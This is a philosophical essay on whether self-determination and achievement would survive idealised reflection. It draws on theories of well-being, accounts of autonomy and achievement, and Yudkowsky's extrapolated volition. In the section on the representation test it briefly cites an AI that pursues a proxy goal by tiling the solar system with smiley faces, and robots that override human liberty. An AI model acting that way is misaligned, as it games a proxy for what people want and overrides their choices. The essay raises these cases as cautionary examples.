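# Self-determination and achievement as human values under idealised reflection

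## What it means for a value to survive idealised reflection

Self-determination, which philosophers also call personal autonomy, means directing one's own life by one's own judgement. An achievement is a real result that a person brings about through their own difficult and competent activity. Many people say they want both for reasons other than the good feelings that come with them. One way to test whether such wants are well founded is to imagine the person thinking with full information, no errors of reasoning and ample time. This imagined thinking is called idealised reflection, and a want survives it if the person would still have the want at the end. Whether a want survives matters for theories of what makes a life go well. It also matters for some proposals for very powerful AI systems, which would have the system act on what people would want after such reflection.

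Suppose a woman owns a plot of land and can afford one house. A contractor would build a sound one in six months. She says she wants to build it herself, which would take three years of evenings and weekends. She has never laid a brick, so the walls will lean and the roof will probably leak. What would she want if she knew everything relevant, including the damp in the second winter, the quarrels, how proud she will be and how soon the pride will fade?

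She might have thought that building it herself was cheaper, learn that it isn't, and call the contractor. She might have been after the pride, and learn that a course in cabinet-making would give her as much of it along with a dry bedroom. Or she might take in all of this and still want to build. Even then it isn't obvious what has survived, because self-determination and achievement come apart here. If she weighs the matter and hires the contractor, she has directed her own life and built nothing. If she builds because her father insists on it, she has made a house and decided very little. (Whether a leaking house is an achievement at all is a fair question, since achievement takes some competence.)

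In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill granted that a person who never chose a plan of life might still be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way", but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He then imagined automatons in human form that build the houses, grow the corn and fight the battles, and held that exchanging even the flawed men and women of his day for them would be a considerable loss. Since the automatons do the same work, the loss must lie in something other than what the work produces. Mill thought individual spontaneity had worth on its own account, and complained that people hardly recognised this. He also pointed to its benefits, arguing that judgement, like muscle, improves only with use, and that original people discover things from which everyone else can learn. Someone could accept that spontaneity has these benefits without accepting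 that it has worth on its own account.

### Final and instrumental value

A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things with only instrumental value. Many things have both kinds. Hooker says this of every other good he discusses, including autonomy and achievement. Running your own life and finishing difficult projects tend to bring pleasure, skill and praise, so the fact that people want autonomy and achievement doesn't show whether they want them for their own sake.

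Hooker tests whether achievement is an element of well-being by comparing two possible lives for the same person, as alike as possible except that one contains more significant achievement. If that life is no better for her, achievement isn't an element of well-being. If it is better, a sceptic can say this is only because the extra achievement must have brought extra pleasure, knowledge or friendship. Hooker replies that it need not have, since people give up pleasure and friends for the sake of a goal, and some never learn that they reached it. He makes the same argument for autonomy. A person who decides more for herself will also make more mistakes, so we can imagine two lives that differ in autonomy but are equal in every other good. In both cases, he judges the life with more achievement or autonomy to be better.

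The reply shows that the comparison is possible, but not that anyone makes it well. A reader who has spent a lifetime seeing achievement rewarded may keep counting the rewards even when told to set them aside. Guy Fletcher (2013) recommends a similar comparison in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* and concedes that its results can be overturned for this sort of reason. Idealised reflection is partly an attempt to avoid this mistake by asking for the judgement of someone who no longer makes it.

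Many writers use "intrinsic" where this report uses "final". The difference matters for achievement because "final" leaves open whether a thing valued for its own sake must be valued for its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe a traditional view on which valuing a thing for its own sake just is valuing it for those properties. Critics of that view hold that some things have final value because of how they relate to other things. Suppose the contractor made an exact copy of the woman's crooked house, with all the same internal properties. If she treasures her house for its own sake but doesn't care about the copy, she is responding to the fact that she built hers. One could reply that she really values the act of building rather than the house.

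### Where theories of well-being place the two goods

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for a person, as opposed to what is good for others or morally good. Derek Parfit sorted such theories into three families in 1984, and his division became standard. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it, and Fletcher would also divide the theories differently.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is finally good for a person and only suffering finally bad, so they can grant self-determination and achievement instrumental value at most. Hooker gives the example of an amateur detective who spends the last five years of her life on the disappearance of a child and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved the case. She has had the same pleasures as if she had been right, so on the hedonist's account the failure in itself does not make her life worse. Most people balk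 at that, and at the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that supplies any experience one likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sets out a good hedonist reply. People tend to find more pleasure by losing themselves in an activity they believe worthwhile than by aiming at pleasure directly, so the belief that achievement matters for its own sake could be useful but false. A hedonist therefore needn't expect a well-informed person to stop wanting achievement, and wouldn't have to give up hedonism if that person went on wanting it.

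Desire theorists hold that a thing is good for a person because it fulfils her desires. Self-determination and achievement have no fixed place on this view: they are good for those who want them. What needs settling is which desires count, and a series of awkward cases has pushed many desire theorists towards idealisation:

- A furious boy wants, at this moment, to shoot himself to spite his mother. Fulfilling the desire of the moment would plainly not be best for him, so the theory has to look at desires over a whole life.
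- Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which a free supply then satisfies. If the sum of fulfilled desires were what counted, everyone would have reason to become addicted. Desires about the shape of one's life must therefore count for more.
- An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may leave to be a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life and chooses to stay. His desire is about the shape of his life, yet he might well have been better off outside.

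The monk's case leads to the informed-desire theory, on which the best life for a person is the one she would want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts. The facts must be non-evaluative because, if they included "achievement is good for you", she would want achievement for that reason, and her wanting it would not be evidence that it is good for her. The restriction also allows odd results. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, and others think the case refutes the theory.

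Any appeal to an informed self faces two further difficulties. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, reports the worry that a person's idealised counterpart might differ so much from her that the counterpart's preferences are a poor guide to her own good. The Stanford entry adds that when a desire is merely hypothetical, the actual person has no desire to fulfil. If the woman would want to build once informed but doesn't want to now, giving her a trowel satisfies no desire she has. A theorist who insists that it benefits her anyway has in effect moved to the third family, and is using informed desire only to find out what is good.

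The third family is objective list theory, on which several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Self-determination and achievement can be final goods on this theory without further argument about anyone's psychology, but the lists differ. Hooker's list contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, while Fletcher's contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher says he has not yet run his comparison on autonomy, so its absence from his list isn't a rejection. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist or alienate a person from her own good. Fletcher answers that every item on his list already involves her favourable attitudes, since nobody, for example, achieves something without having aimed at it.

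The families of theories also disagree about what an informed want would show. Fletcher, quoting David Sobel, separates a desire that grounds a person's good from one that only tracks it. For an informed-desire theorist, the woman's informed want to build makes building good for her. For an objective list theorist, it is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that building was already good for her. A hedonist can treat it as a fact about her motivation that settles nothing about value. Whether the want would survive reflection and whether building is good for her are therefore separate questions, and only some theories let us infer the second directly from the first.

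### Fred and the boxes

An extrapolated volition is what a person would want after idealised reflection, as worked out by some procedure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A. In this case, the procedure only has to correct one false belief.

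Yudkowsky states the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways. First, Fred would be disappointed with A and would have been happier with B. Second, looking back, he would regret choosing A but be satisfied with B. Third, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because he guessed it was there. Fourth, he would have chosen B if he had known the answer to a simple question of fact. The case is easy because all four lead to the same choice, box B.

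In the case of the house, happiness, informed choice and predicted regret may not all favour the same option. The woman might know she would be happier in the contractor's house and still choose to build her own. She might also be content looking back on either choice, in which case predicted regret would favour neither. Fred's desire for the diamond stays fixed when his beliefs about the boxes change, because the diamond is his end and the box is only a means to it. We don't know whether building the house herself is an end for the woman, like the diamond, or a means, like the box.

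A second complication is how one helps. Yudkowsky's list of options includes advising Fred, opening the boxes so that he can look, handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. Any of these could get Fred the diamond, but they give him very different roles in getting it. Opening the boxes leaves the decision to Fred, whereas secretly moving the diamond leaves him pleased with a wrong judgement. The last option is to let Fred make his own mistake so that he learns to be careful with future boxes. That reason is instrumental, whereas a person who gives self-determination final value would say that it matters that Fred decides for himself, even if he learns nothing.

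Extrapolation also gets harder quickly. Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions that he can't yet pose. Those years could change him in different ways, and the different Freds would probably write different programs. Asking whether a person would still want to run her own life is more like this case than the one with the boxes, because the thinking needed to answer the question could change her.

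### Three tests

The question whether a value survives idealised reflection contains at least three questions, and it helps to give each a name.

To pass the endorsement test, a good must be something an informed person would still want for its own sake. A woman who drops her plan to build when she learns the true price of timber shows that she wanted to build in order to save money. To pass, her desire to build must remain after she learns what building leads to and what else would bring the same results. It doesn't pass if it remains only because building is the easiest way for her to feel proud.

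The agreement test is whether different people's extrapolated wants would agree closely enough for someone to combine them. One person's wants may be consistent with each other and still conflict with her neighbour's. The test comes from Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. He allows that they might not agree, and counts "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'" among the possible answers. Self-determination poses a difficulty for this test, because two neighbours who each want to decide what happens to the lane they share want the same kind of thing but can't both have it.

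A good passes the representation test if a procedure could represent it without replacing it with something else. When a procedure can't measure a good directly, its designers will be tempted to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the good. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect human life and prevent pain with no regard for liberty. The house example could go wrong in more ordinary ways. A procedure that counts completed houses as achievement might supply a kit so simple that no one could fail to assemble it, and one that counts options as self-determination might offer forty colours of front door.

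A good can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Self-determination could pass the test of endorsement but fail the test of agreement if every informed person wanted it for its own sake but their claims to it conflicted, as with the neighbours and the lane. Achievement could do the reverse if informed people all wanted it, but only for the pleasure it gives, just as nearly everyone wants money for what it buys. Blades of grass are easy to represent, since a machine can count them exactly, but that is no reason to expect informed people to want to count them. A whole population might also firmly want people to do difficult things by their own efforts, and want this for its own sake, but still get the kit houses.

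## Conceptual analysis of self-determination

Directing one's own life by one's own judgement may mean several different things. The woman with the plot of land might be good at planning but never make any plans. She might make plans and find that the council has already decided what can be built on her land. Or her village might win independence from a distant government, and its new assembly might then forbid people to build their own houses. In each case, people could disagree about whether she has self-determination.

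Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, sets out three positions on whether autonomy is a single concept. A monist holds that there is one privileged concept of autonomy, and that other uses of the word either interpret that concept or have nothing to do with it. An unstructured pluralist holds that the word labels a jumble of ideas that nobody can unify. Knutzen prefers a structured pluralism, on which the ideas are distinct but a good theory can show how they fit together. The choice matters for the endorsement test because, if there is no single thing called self-determination, an informed person can't want it for its own sake, though she might still want each of several things that go by the name.

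### Capacity, exercise, right and group

Joel Feinberg distinguished at least four meanings of "autonomy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). It can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, or a set of rights over one's own life. Most adults have the capacity, but someone who always lets her father decide doesn't exercise it, and someone with a gun to her head can't. The capacity and its exercise could also differ in value. A person might care about being able to run her life while happily leaving most of it to others, just as I can be glad that I am able to swim without much wanting to get into the water.

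The right to be left alone concerns what other people may do to a person, and it holds even if she makes every decision by tossing a coin. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) distinguishes this sort of personal sovereignty from autonomy understood as something good for a person. People who resent interference may be defending the right without believing that infringing it would make their lives go worse. Amartya Sen proved that even very small rights of this kind can conflict with what everyone prefers.

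The self-government of a group is another sense of the word, and the oldest. Knutzen traces "autonomy" to the Greek politics of the fifth century BCE, when a city typically counted as autonomous if it had its own army and walls, paid no tribute and made its own laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) starts by comparing personal autonomy with political self-government and shows where the comparison fails. An army and the president it dictates to are two parties, each with its own view and power, but an addict moved by a craving is only one person, so it is hard to explain what makes the craving an outside force.

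A group can also have more or less self-determination than its members. A nation can win independence from a colonial power and still let fathers choose their daughters' husbands. If a procedure for idealised reflection showed that nearly everyone wants self-determination, the result might combine people who want national independence with people who want to choose whom they marry.

### Four accounts

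Harry Frankfurt published a theory of free will in 1971 that other philosophers adopted as a theory of autonomy. It is based on desires about desires. A person has a first-order desire when she wants to do something, and a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt imagined three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to move him, but the craving moves him instead. The willing addict is glad that the craving moves him, and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire moves him. As an account of self-determination, the theory implies that the willing addict governs himself even though he couldn't stop if he tried.

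It is unclear why an addict's desire about his craving should count as what he himself wants any more than the craving does. If it needs the support of a still higher desire, that desire will need support too. Frankfurt came to think it enough that the person is satisfied with the higher desire, meaning that no further desire of his conflicts with it. Michael Bratman and David Velleman objected that a person may have no conflicting desire because he is depressed. They ask instead whether he treats the desire as a reason for acting.

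Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, thinks this is still too simple. Sally, for example, knows that planes are safer than cars and considers her fear of flying irrational, but she sees the fear as part of who she is and takes it as a good reason to drive. She endorses the fear as a reason for action without endorsing it as reasonable. Killmister concludes that these are two kinds of endorsement, that one can occur without the other, and that a person can have more autonomy in one respect and less in another.

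On Frankfurt's account, a person's autonomy depends only on how her mind is arranged now. Alfred Mele devised a case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) to show that her past matters too. Ann is a philosopher who works long hours because she has come, over the years, to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is equally talented but has many other interests. Her dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values and erase her competing ones. Beth now endorses her working life as fully as Ann does. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous in living this way, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and she can't now get rid of the new values.

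Under John Christman's historical condition, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after learning how she came to have it.

Any historical account has to separate brainwashing from upbringing, since nobody chooses her first values. One way is to say that education engages a child's reasoning and indoctrination disables it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy expresses doubt that anyone can draw this line without already relying on an idea of self-government. Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if events beyond her control fully determine her motives, so for them Ann would be no more self-governing than Beth in a deterministic world.

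Perhaps Beth's self-determination depends on which reasons she can still notice. On a reasons-responsive account, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Knutzen defends an account of this kind that puts the capacity to discern and pursue what really matters before having desires that are truly one's own.

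Othello is an awkward case for this view. Suppose he is so jealous that no evidence could have persuaded him that Desdemona was faithful. He then seems to fail the condition, yet most readers will think that he alone was the author of the killing. A defender can say that he governed himself badly, but must then explain when bad self-government stops being self-government at all. A weaker version requires only that a person respond to her own reasoning, and Othello might meet that condition.

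The strong version also depends on which values are the right ones. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts theories that allow an autonomous person any values she accepts on her own with theories that treat seriously flawed values as a sign that she lacks autonomy. Critics worry that the second kind lets officials discount anyone whose values they dislike. Knutzen argues that his account needn't have illiberal consequences. Even so, a procedure using such an account would require some knowledge of what is valuable before it could be used to identify who was directing her own life.

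How much a person has to decide plays little part in these accounts, but it is central to Joseph Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an autonomous person is partly the author of his own life, which requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, whose only choices are trivial ones such as when to eat and sleep. He also imagined a woman on a small desert island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal, so that she can think only about how to escape it and all her choices are matters of life and death. Both may think clearly, endorse their motives and have ordinary pasts, but Raz held that neither has an autonomous life.

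In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that we should ask about the best range of options rather than an adequate one. He also argues, against Raz, that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range.

Some of the disagreement among these philosophers arises because they are writing about different things. Frankfurt was concerned with particular desires and acts, and Raz with a whole life. A smoker who can't quit may still run the rest of her life very well. A novice who takes a vow of obedience chooses how to live, but gives up thousands of smaller choices by doing so.

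### A contented wife

Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and tends not to form interests of her own. Nobody forces her to live this way, and she does it gladly and proudly. Hill's description leaves her past open, so it could fit either of two imagined women, Agnes and Clara. Agnes grew up in a town where parents, school and church taught every girl to put her husband first, and she never met a woman who did otherwise. Clara wanted to be a surveyor, but over ten years her husband talked her out of it by flattering her, lying about her abilities and quietly undermining her friendships. Agnes and Clara now have the same outlook and abilities, and would answer any question about what they want in the same words. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want what her circumstances leave open to her.

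On Frankfurt's account, both women govern themselves, since each wants to serve her husband and wants that desire to guide her. Gerald Dworkin similarly accepted that the deferential wife in Hill's example governs herself, because she chooses her deference freely. The usual objection is that whatever produced a woman's desire to serve probably also produced her approval of it, in which case her approval is little evidence that she governs herself.

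Applying Christman's condition means imagining that we tell Agnes and Clara where their preferences came from. Agnes is untroubled, since everyone learns from their parents, so she passes. Clara may be horrified and fail. But if her husband manipulated her thoroughly enough, she will say that he understood her better than she understood herself, and she will pass too. That seems backwards, because it means that a more skilful manipulator leaves his victim more autonomous. Christman therefore adds that the reflection must be free of distorting influences. This excludes Clara but makes Agnes's case doubtful, because a lifetime of sermons might also be a distorting influence. Mele's condition excludes Clara whatever she says, at least if the lies and isolation bypassed her judgement. It is harder to apply to Agnes, because her teaching began before she had much judgement to bypass.

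A reasons-responsive theorist would look at what Agnes and Clara can do now. Suppose each husband begins to gamble away the savings. If his wife could see this as a reason to take charge of the money, and could act on it, she responds to at least some of the reasons that matter. If it can't occur to her that her own interests count, she can't recognise a whole class of those reasons. The theorist would judge both women the same way, since their pasts matter only as an explanation of what they can't recognise. Philosophers including Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana add a requirement about values. On such a view, a woman who can't recognise her own equal standing lacks autonomy however carefully she reasons.

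If Agnes's town really offers women no other life, she fails Raz's conditions because she lacks options. Clara fails them because she lacks independence, even if every surveyor in the city is hiring. If Hill's wife had neither of these pasts, and had plenty of options and an honest husband, Raz's conditions would give us much less reason to object. Anyone who still thought she lacked self-determination would have to find the fault in her attitude.

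These verdicts would lead to different actions. Someone who applies Raz's conditions would try to widen Agnes's options in her town, someone who thinks she can't see her own interests as reasons would try to help her see them, and someone who follows Frankfurt would find nothing to put right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader and a co-author, McGill, think that the two sides in this debate often talk past each other. One side wants a concept of autonomy that expresses what is wrong with oppression, while the other wants one that takes account of many points of view, including Agnes's. Neither side has to say that her testimony counts for nothing or that someone else may take over her decisions.

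### Three doubts about final value

Even if we could agree on an account, self-determination might be good only under certain conditions, or only for what comes of it.

Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue what is good. He argued that someone who does wrong autonomously, such as a burglar who plans his own burglary, is no better for having acted autonomously and is probably worse.

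But a condition on a thing's value needn't make that value instrumental. A birthday party is worth holding only if there are guests, yet nobody holds one as a means to having guests. Raz can likewise say that choosing has final value, but only when the options are good. One can also dispute the condition itself. The burglar example shows how autonomy bears on our moral judgement of a person, whereas the question here is whether autonomy makes his life better for him. According to Franklin-Hall, Ronald Dworkin thought that living by one's own convictions is valuable whether or not they are correct. Even if the condition holds, many choices aren't between good and evil. The woman with the plot can build the house or hire the contractor, and since neither option is wicked, Raz's condition gives her no reason to care less about deciding for herself.

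A second doubt is that self-determination matters only in societies built around it. Raz argued that where work, marriage and home all depend on individual choice, people can prosper only by being autonomous. In a village where parents arrange marriages and sons inherit trades, a person might do well without choosing much. Historians of philosophy generally regard the idea that individual autonomy is a basic value as modern. So perhaps informed modern people would want self-determination only because their society is organised around it, just as informed people in Britain want to drive on the left because everyone else there does.

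One reply is that people in the village can lose something too. A boy with a gift for music whose father makes him become a tanner is worse off, even if nobody there has a word for what he lacks. This reply is weaker than it looks, because what he lacks may be music rather than self-determination.

A better reply is that the argument shows autonomy to be more useful in some societies, not worthless in others. Autonomy also doesn't require rejecting the village's ways. Will Kymlicka holds that a person must be able to question any particular practice, but needn't step back from all of them at once. A tanner's son who considers the trade and keeps it has exercised his judgement. Still, philosophical argument alone seems unlikely to rule out that self-determination has final value only in modern societies. If it does, it could pass the endorsement test among their members but fail the agreement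 test for humanity as a whole.

The third doubt comes from Mill's claim in *On Liberty* that even ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* reads Mill as holding that liberties which protect individual autonomy will promote general happiness. On this argument, we should let people run their own lives because they know their own interests best. That reason would no longer apply if somebody else came to know a person's interests better than she did. The operators of a successful extrapolation procedure would be in roughly that position.

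We can imagine an adviser who is never wrong offering to choose a woman's work, friends and husband. If she believes he is never wrong and still refuses, she must care about something besides getting the best results. Mill could agree, since he also thought that spontaneity had worth in itself.

Her refusal might instead rest on her right to be left alone, since overruling a competent adult for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes. She could consistently believe that the adviser would wrong her by overruling her and that her life would go better if he did. To set this right aside, suppose that she invites him in and could send him away at any time, so that nobody wrongs her. Anyone who thinks something is missing from the excellent life that follows is treating the exercise of self-determination as a final good.

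### The shared core and the open choices

On all four accounts, the unwilling addict can count as lacking self-determination, because his view about what to do makes no difference to what he does. The core of self-determination, then, is that a person can form a judgement about how to act and that this judgement governs what she does. The man in the pit has this core but almost no options. The core is therefore separate from a good range of options, and an informed person might want one for its own sake and the other as a means. "Self-determination" names a group of related goods, and a procedure would have to test each separately.

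Its designers would also have to decide whether the wants of Agnes and Clara enter the calculation as they stand. Checking that a want is stable won't be enough. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith describe a mother who stays confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee whatever the evidence. They would say that the belief is truly hers because it is so stable, but they deny that this makes her autonomous. Idealised reflection would at least correct the mother, who is ignoring evidence. It might not change Agnes's preference for serving her husband, which needn't rest on any false belief. Clara would learn that her husband had lied about her abilities, but by then she might simply like her life.

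The designers would have to decide how many options to keep open and whether to include bad ones, which Wall thinks some people need. They would also have to choose between protecting people's capacity to decide, encouraging them to use it, and respecting their right to be left alone. For example, a system that gave excellent advice on every question might respect everyone's rights but leave people with less and less practice at deciding.

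Anyone extrapolating a person's values would also need a way to tell whether she has changed her mind or only lost her understanding of why something mattered. Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. He now has Alzheimer's disease and walks half-dressed around his care home, apparently content. If he could still understand why privacy had mattered to him and reflect critically on it, Franklin-Hall would say that he had revised his values. If he can't, his old concern for privacy still bears on what is good for him. Extrapolation isn't meant to take abilities away, as dementia does. But a person who no longer cared about running her own life after extrapolation might have recognised that the concern was misguided, or might only have forgotten what it was like to have it.

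## Conceptual analysis of achievement

If the woman with the plot builds her house, it counts as her achievement only when it is due to her in the right way. Philosophers disagree about what the right way is. Their answers affect whether an informed person who still wanted to achieve things would be wanting the result, the struggle, the exercise of skill, or to have done what few others could do.

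### A difficult process and its product

Much of the recent debate concerns Gwen Bradford's account in *Achievement* (2015), which she summarises in *Featured Philosop-her*. On her view, an achievement is a process that ends in a product. The product can be separate from the process, like a novel, or it can be the activity itself, like playing a piece of music. The product needn't be valuable. Paula Radcliffe's record marathon was an achievement, even though there is nothing valuable in being on the far side of a finish line.

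For Bradford, an achievement must be difficult as well as being a process that ends in a product, since an acorn's growth into an oak is also such a process. She understands difficulty as effort, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm, but not for her. According to von Kriegstein's (2016) *Review of Gwen Bradford*, she counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise an undemanding task could become harder than a very demanding one just by going on long enough. She also holds that the amount of intense effort that makes a task difficult depends on the kind of task, so a board game can be difficult with much less of it than a marathon.

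Von Kriegstein objects that every activity belongs to many kinds. Three years of evenings may be a lot of effort for a home improvement but ordinary for building a house alone, and it would be strange if whether someone has achieved anything depended on which comparison we have in mind. He also complains that Bradford does not analyse effort itself. In *Effort and Achievement* (2017), he argues that writers on the subject use quite different notions of effort and so talk past each other.

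Bradford's last condition is that the process must competently cause the product. Roughly, the person must have enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring the result about. Her competent work must also be what produces the result. If she builds the walls of a house well, but a storm flattens them and a neighbour rebuilds them, her competence didn't produce the rebuilt walls. The condition still leaves room for luck, and Bradford counts both the development of penicillin and a narrow win over very skilled runners as achievements.

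The leaking house can therefore be an achievement on this account, even though it isn't a good house. But the woman must come to understand bricklaying well enough to deserve credit for the standing walls.

### The will

It is odd that something good should consist partly of difficulty, which people generally try to avoid. Bradford's explanation comes from perfectionism, the theory that it is good for human beings to exercise their most characteristic capacities. Nearly every perfectionist counts rationality among these, and Bradford adds the will. Difficult activity exercises the will, and competent activity exercises rationality. An achievement unites the two in a single process, and she thinks this unity adds some further value. She calls the total the essential value of an achievement, because every achievement has it. Finding a cure for a disease also has the value of the cure itself.

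*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) describes two novelists whom Bradford compares in one of her arguments. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, house and dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford judges that Jones has achieved more and, since the novels are equally good, concludes that the difference in achievement is due to difficulty.

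*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) retells another argument, about a utopia where pressing a button supplies everything we need and a pill prevents boredom. Bradford expects that people there would still find ways to make things hard for themselves, and infers that difficult activity is worth choosing for its own sake. The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't quite support the inference. People who grew up where effort was usually rewarded might keep making an effort out of habit. Their taste for difficulty would pass the endorsement test only if it remained after they had noticed the habit and thought about it.

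Von Kriegstein argues in *Perfection and Success* that perfectionists also can't explain why achieving something is better than failing at it through bad luck. Suppose a landslip destroys the woman's house in the last week of building. She planned as well and worked as hard as she would have if the house had stood, so she exercised her reason and her will just as much. He thinks perfectionists' best reply is to accept that a competent and strenuous failure has whatever is valuable about an achievement. That is hard to believe. When the Wright brothers learned to keep their machines in the air, their local newspaper praised their success above their grit and persistence.

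Someone with independent reasons for being a perfectionist can accept this. It is a bigger problem for anyone who accepts perfectionism because it seems to explain why achievement is good. We could also ask the woman whether she cares if the house stands, supposing she would work just as hard and as well in either case. If she does, she wants something that Bradford's explanation leaves out.

### Luck without skill

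Winning a lottery is not an achievement, even though the result is large. Bradford says that winning is improbable rather than difficult, although someone who seriously tried to win, by buying every ticket he could afford or bribing the officials, would need to make an effort. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, thinks that winning is extremely difficult, because we often call a thing difficult when we mean that anyone who tries it will probably fail. On his view, the winner lacks competence, because nobody without clairvoyance can pick the right numbers in a way that earns credit. On either view, the lottery winner is not a counterexample to Bradford's account.

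Dunkle would drop the competence condition. He considers a man who follows a dowsing rod across a desert and stumbles on buried treasure. Dunkle counts the discovery as a valuable achievement if an average treasure-hunter would have had to work unusually hard to find the treasure, though he gives the man no credit for the effort he spent on the rod. He defends this view with two examples that are more sympathetic. Jack, an ordinary baseball player, misjudges both the pitch and his own swing, and the errors cancel out into a winning home run. Jesuina searches expertly for a wreck in a stretch of the Pacific too large for anyone to cover in a lifetime, and finds it.

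But Bradford can accept Jesuina, who is highly competent and beats long odds, and perhaps Jack, whose swing draws on years of practice. The two accounts clearly disagree only about the man with the rod, and most people would say he had found treasure but achieved very little. Without a competence condition, it is also unclear how Dunkle would exclude the lottery winner, since an average player would need to buy a vast number of tickets to match him.

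### When the task becomes easy

Bradford herself discusses the case of Jascha Heifetz, who plays Paganini's caprices without effort. On her account, the performance isn't an achievement for him, although it is one relative to the class of talented violinists, who would find it hard. Von Kriegstein replies that if the performance is an achievement at all, it must be Heifetz's, because only he played.

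Von Kriegstein tests the natural idea that the footballer Lionel Messi's real achievement was learning to play as he does. Somewhere in the semi-professional leagues there is surely a player who trained as hard as Messi and became mediocre. If achievement depended only on effort, over a match or over a career, their achievements would be equal. Hirji adds that a violinist who practises a piece for months and injures his wrist before the concert has achieved less than if he had played it, though he has acquired the same skill.

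These cases suggest that effort isn't the only thing that makes an achievement great. Von Kriegstein keeps effort as one measure of difficulty and adds another, the likelihood that an adult of average abilities would fail. Carrying furniture downstairs takes intense effort, but hardly anyone fails at it. Harder Olympic dives don't necessarily take more physical effort than easier ones, but most people couldn't do them however hard they tried. The greatest achievements would be difficult in both ways.

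Hirji thinks this still misses something, and adapts an example from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to grammar school and then to the London theatres, and writes masterpieces. Judith does the housework, marries against her will, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper when she can. If Judith struggled harder, Bradford's account gives her achievement more essential value than William's, and more than it would have had with his opportunities. Yet people usually think that injustice kept Judith from achieving what she could have.

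Bradford can answer that William's poems have great value of their own, which may explain why we rank him higher, and that readers may overlook how much Judith had to overcome to write anything. Von Kriegstein's second measure doesn't clearly help, because it could compare Judith either with average people in general or with average people who were as badly placed as she was. Hirji's own diagnosis is that William's difficulties were mostly part of writing poetry, while Judith's mostly kept her from it. Her sonnets are a great achievement as an exercise of will but a small one as poetry.

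Hirji therefore replaces the difficulty condition and defines an achievement as a competently caused product of a process that tests the limit of one of the person's capacities. That capacity might be creative, physical or intellectual, or it might be the will. A violinist may test their limits by playing without strain, so Heifetz's performances can count as achievements. On this definition, there is often no overall answer to who achieved more. Hirji accepts this because it matches our judgements, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to rank a whole population's achievements on one scale.

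Dunkle still ties achievement to difficulty, but he counts a task as difficult if it would take an average competitor more effort than such tasks usually take, regardless of the achiever's own effort. Helga, a painter, produces the best and most influential work of her life in an unusually easy year, and on this view the ease doesn't diminish her achievement. The view also explains why a writer who injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, under his skin before starting an essay hasn't improved his achievement, because his rivals don't do that and the essay would be no harder for them.

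The leaking house does badly by this measure, because an average builder could build one as good with less effort than a house usually takes. Dunkle might answer that we should compare the woman only with other untrained people building alone. He makes a similar point about the jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers: Reinhardt's music should be compared with every other guitarist's, but relearning the guitar after his injury was a different activity from learning it with four good fingers. This is sensible about Reinhardt, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the choice of comparison, which is the problem von Kriegstein found with Bradford's thresholds.

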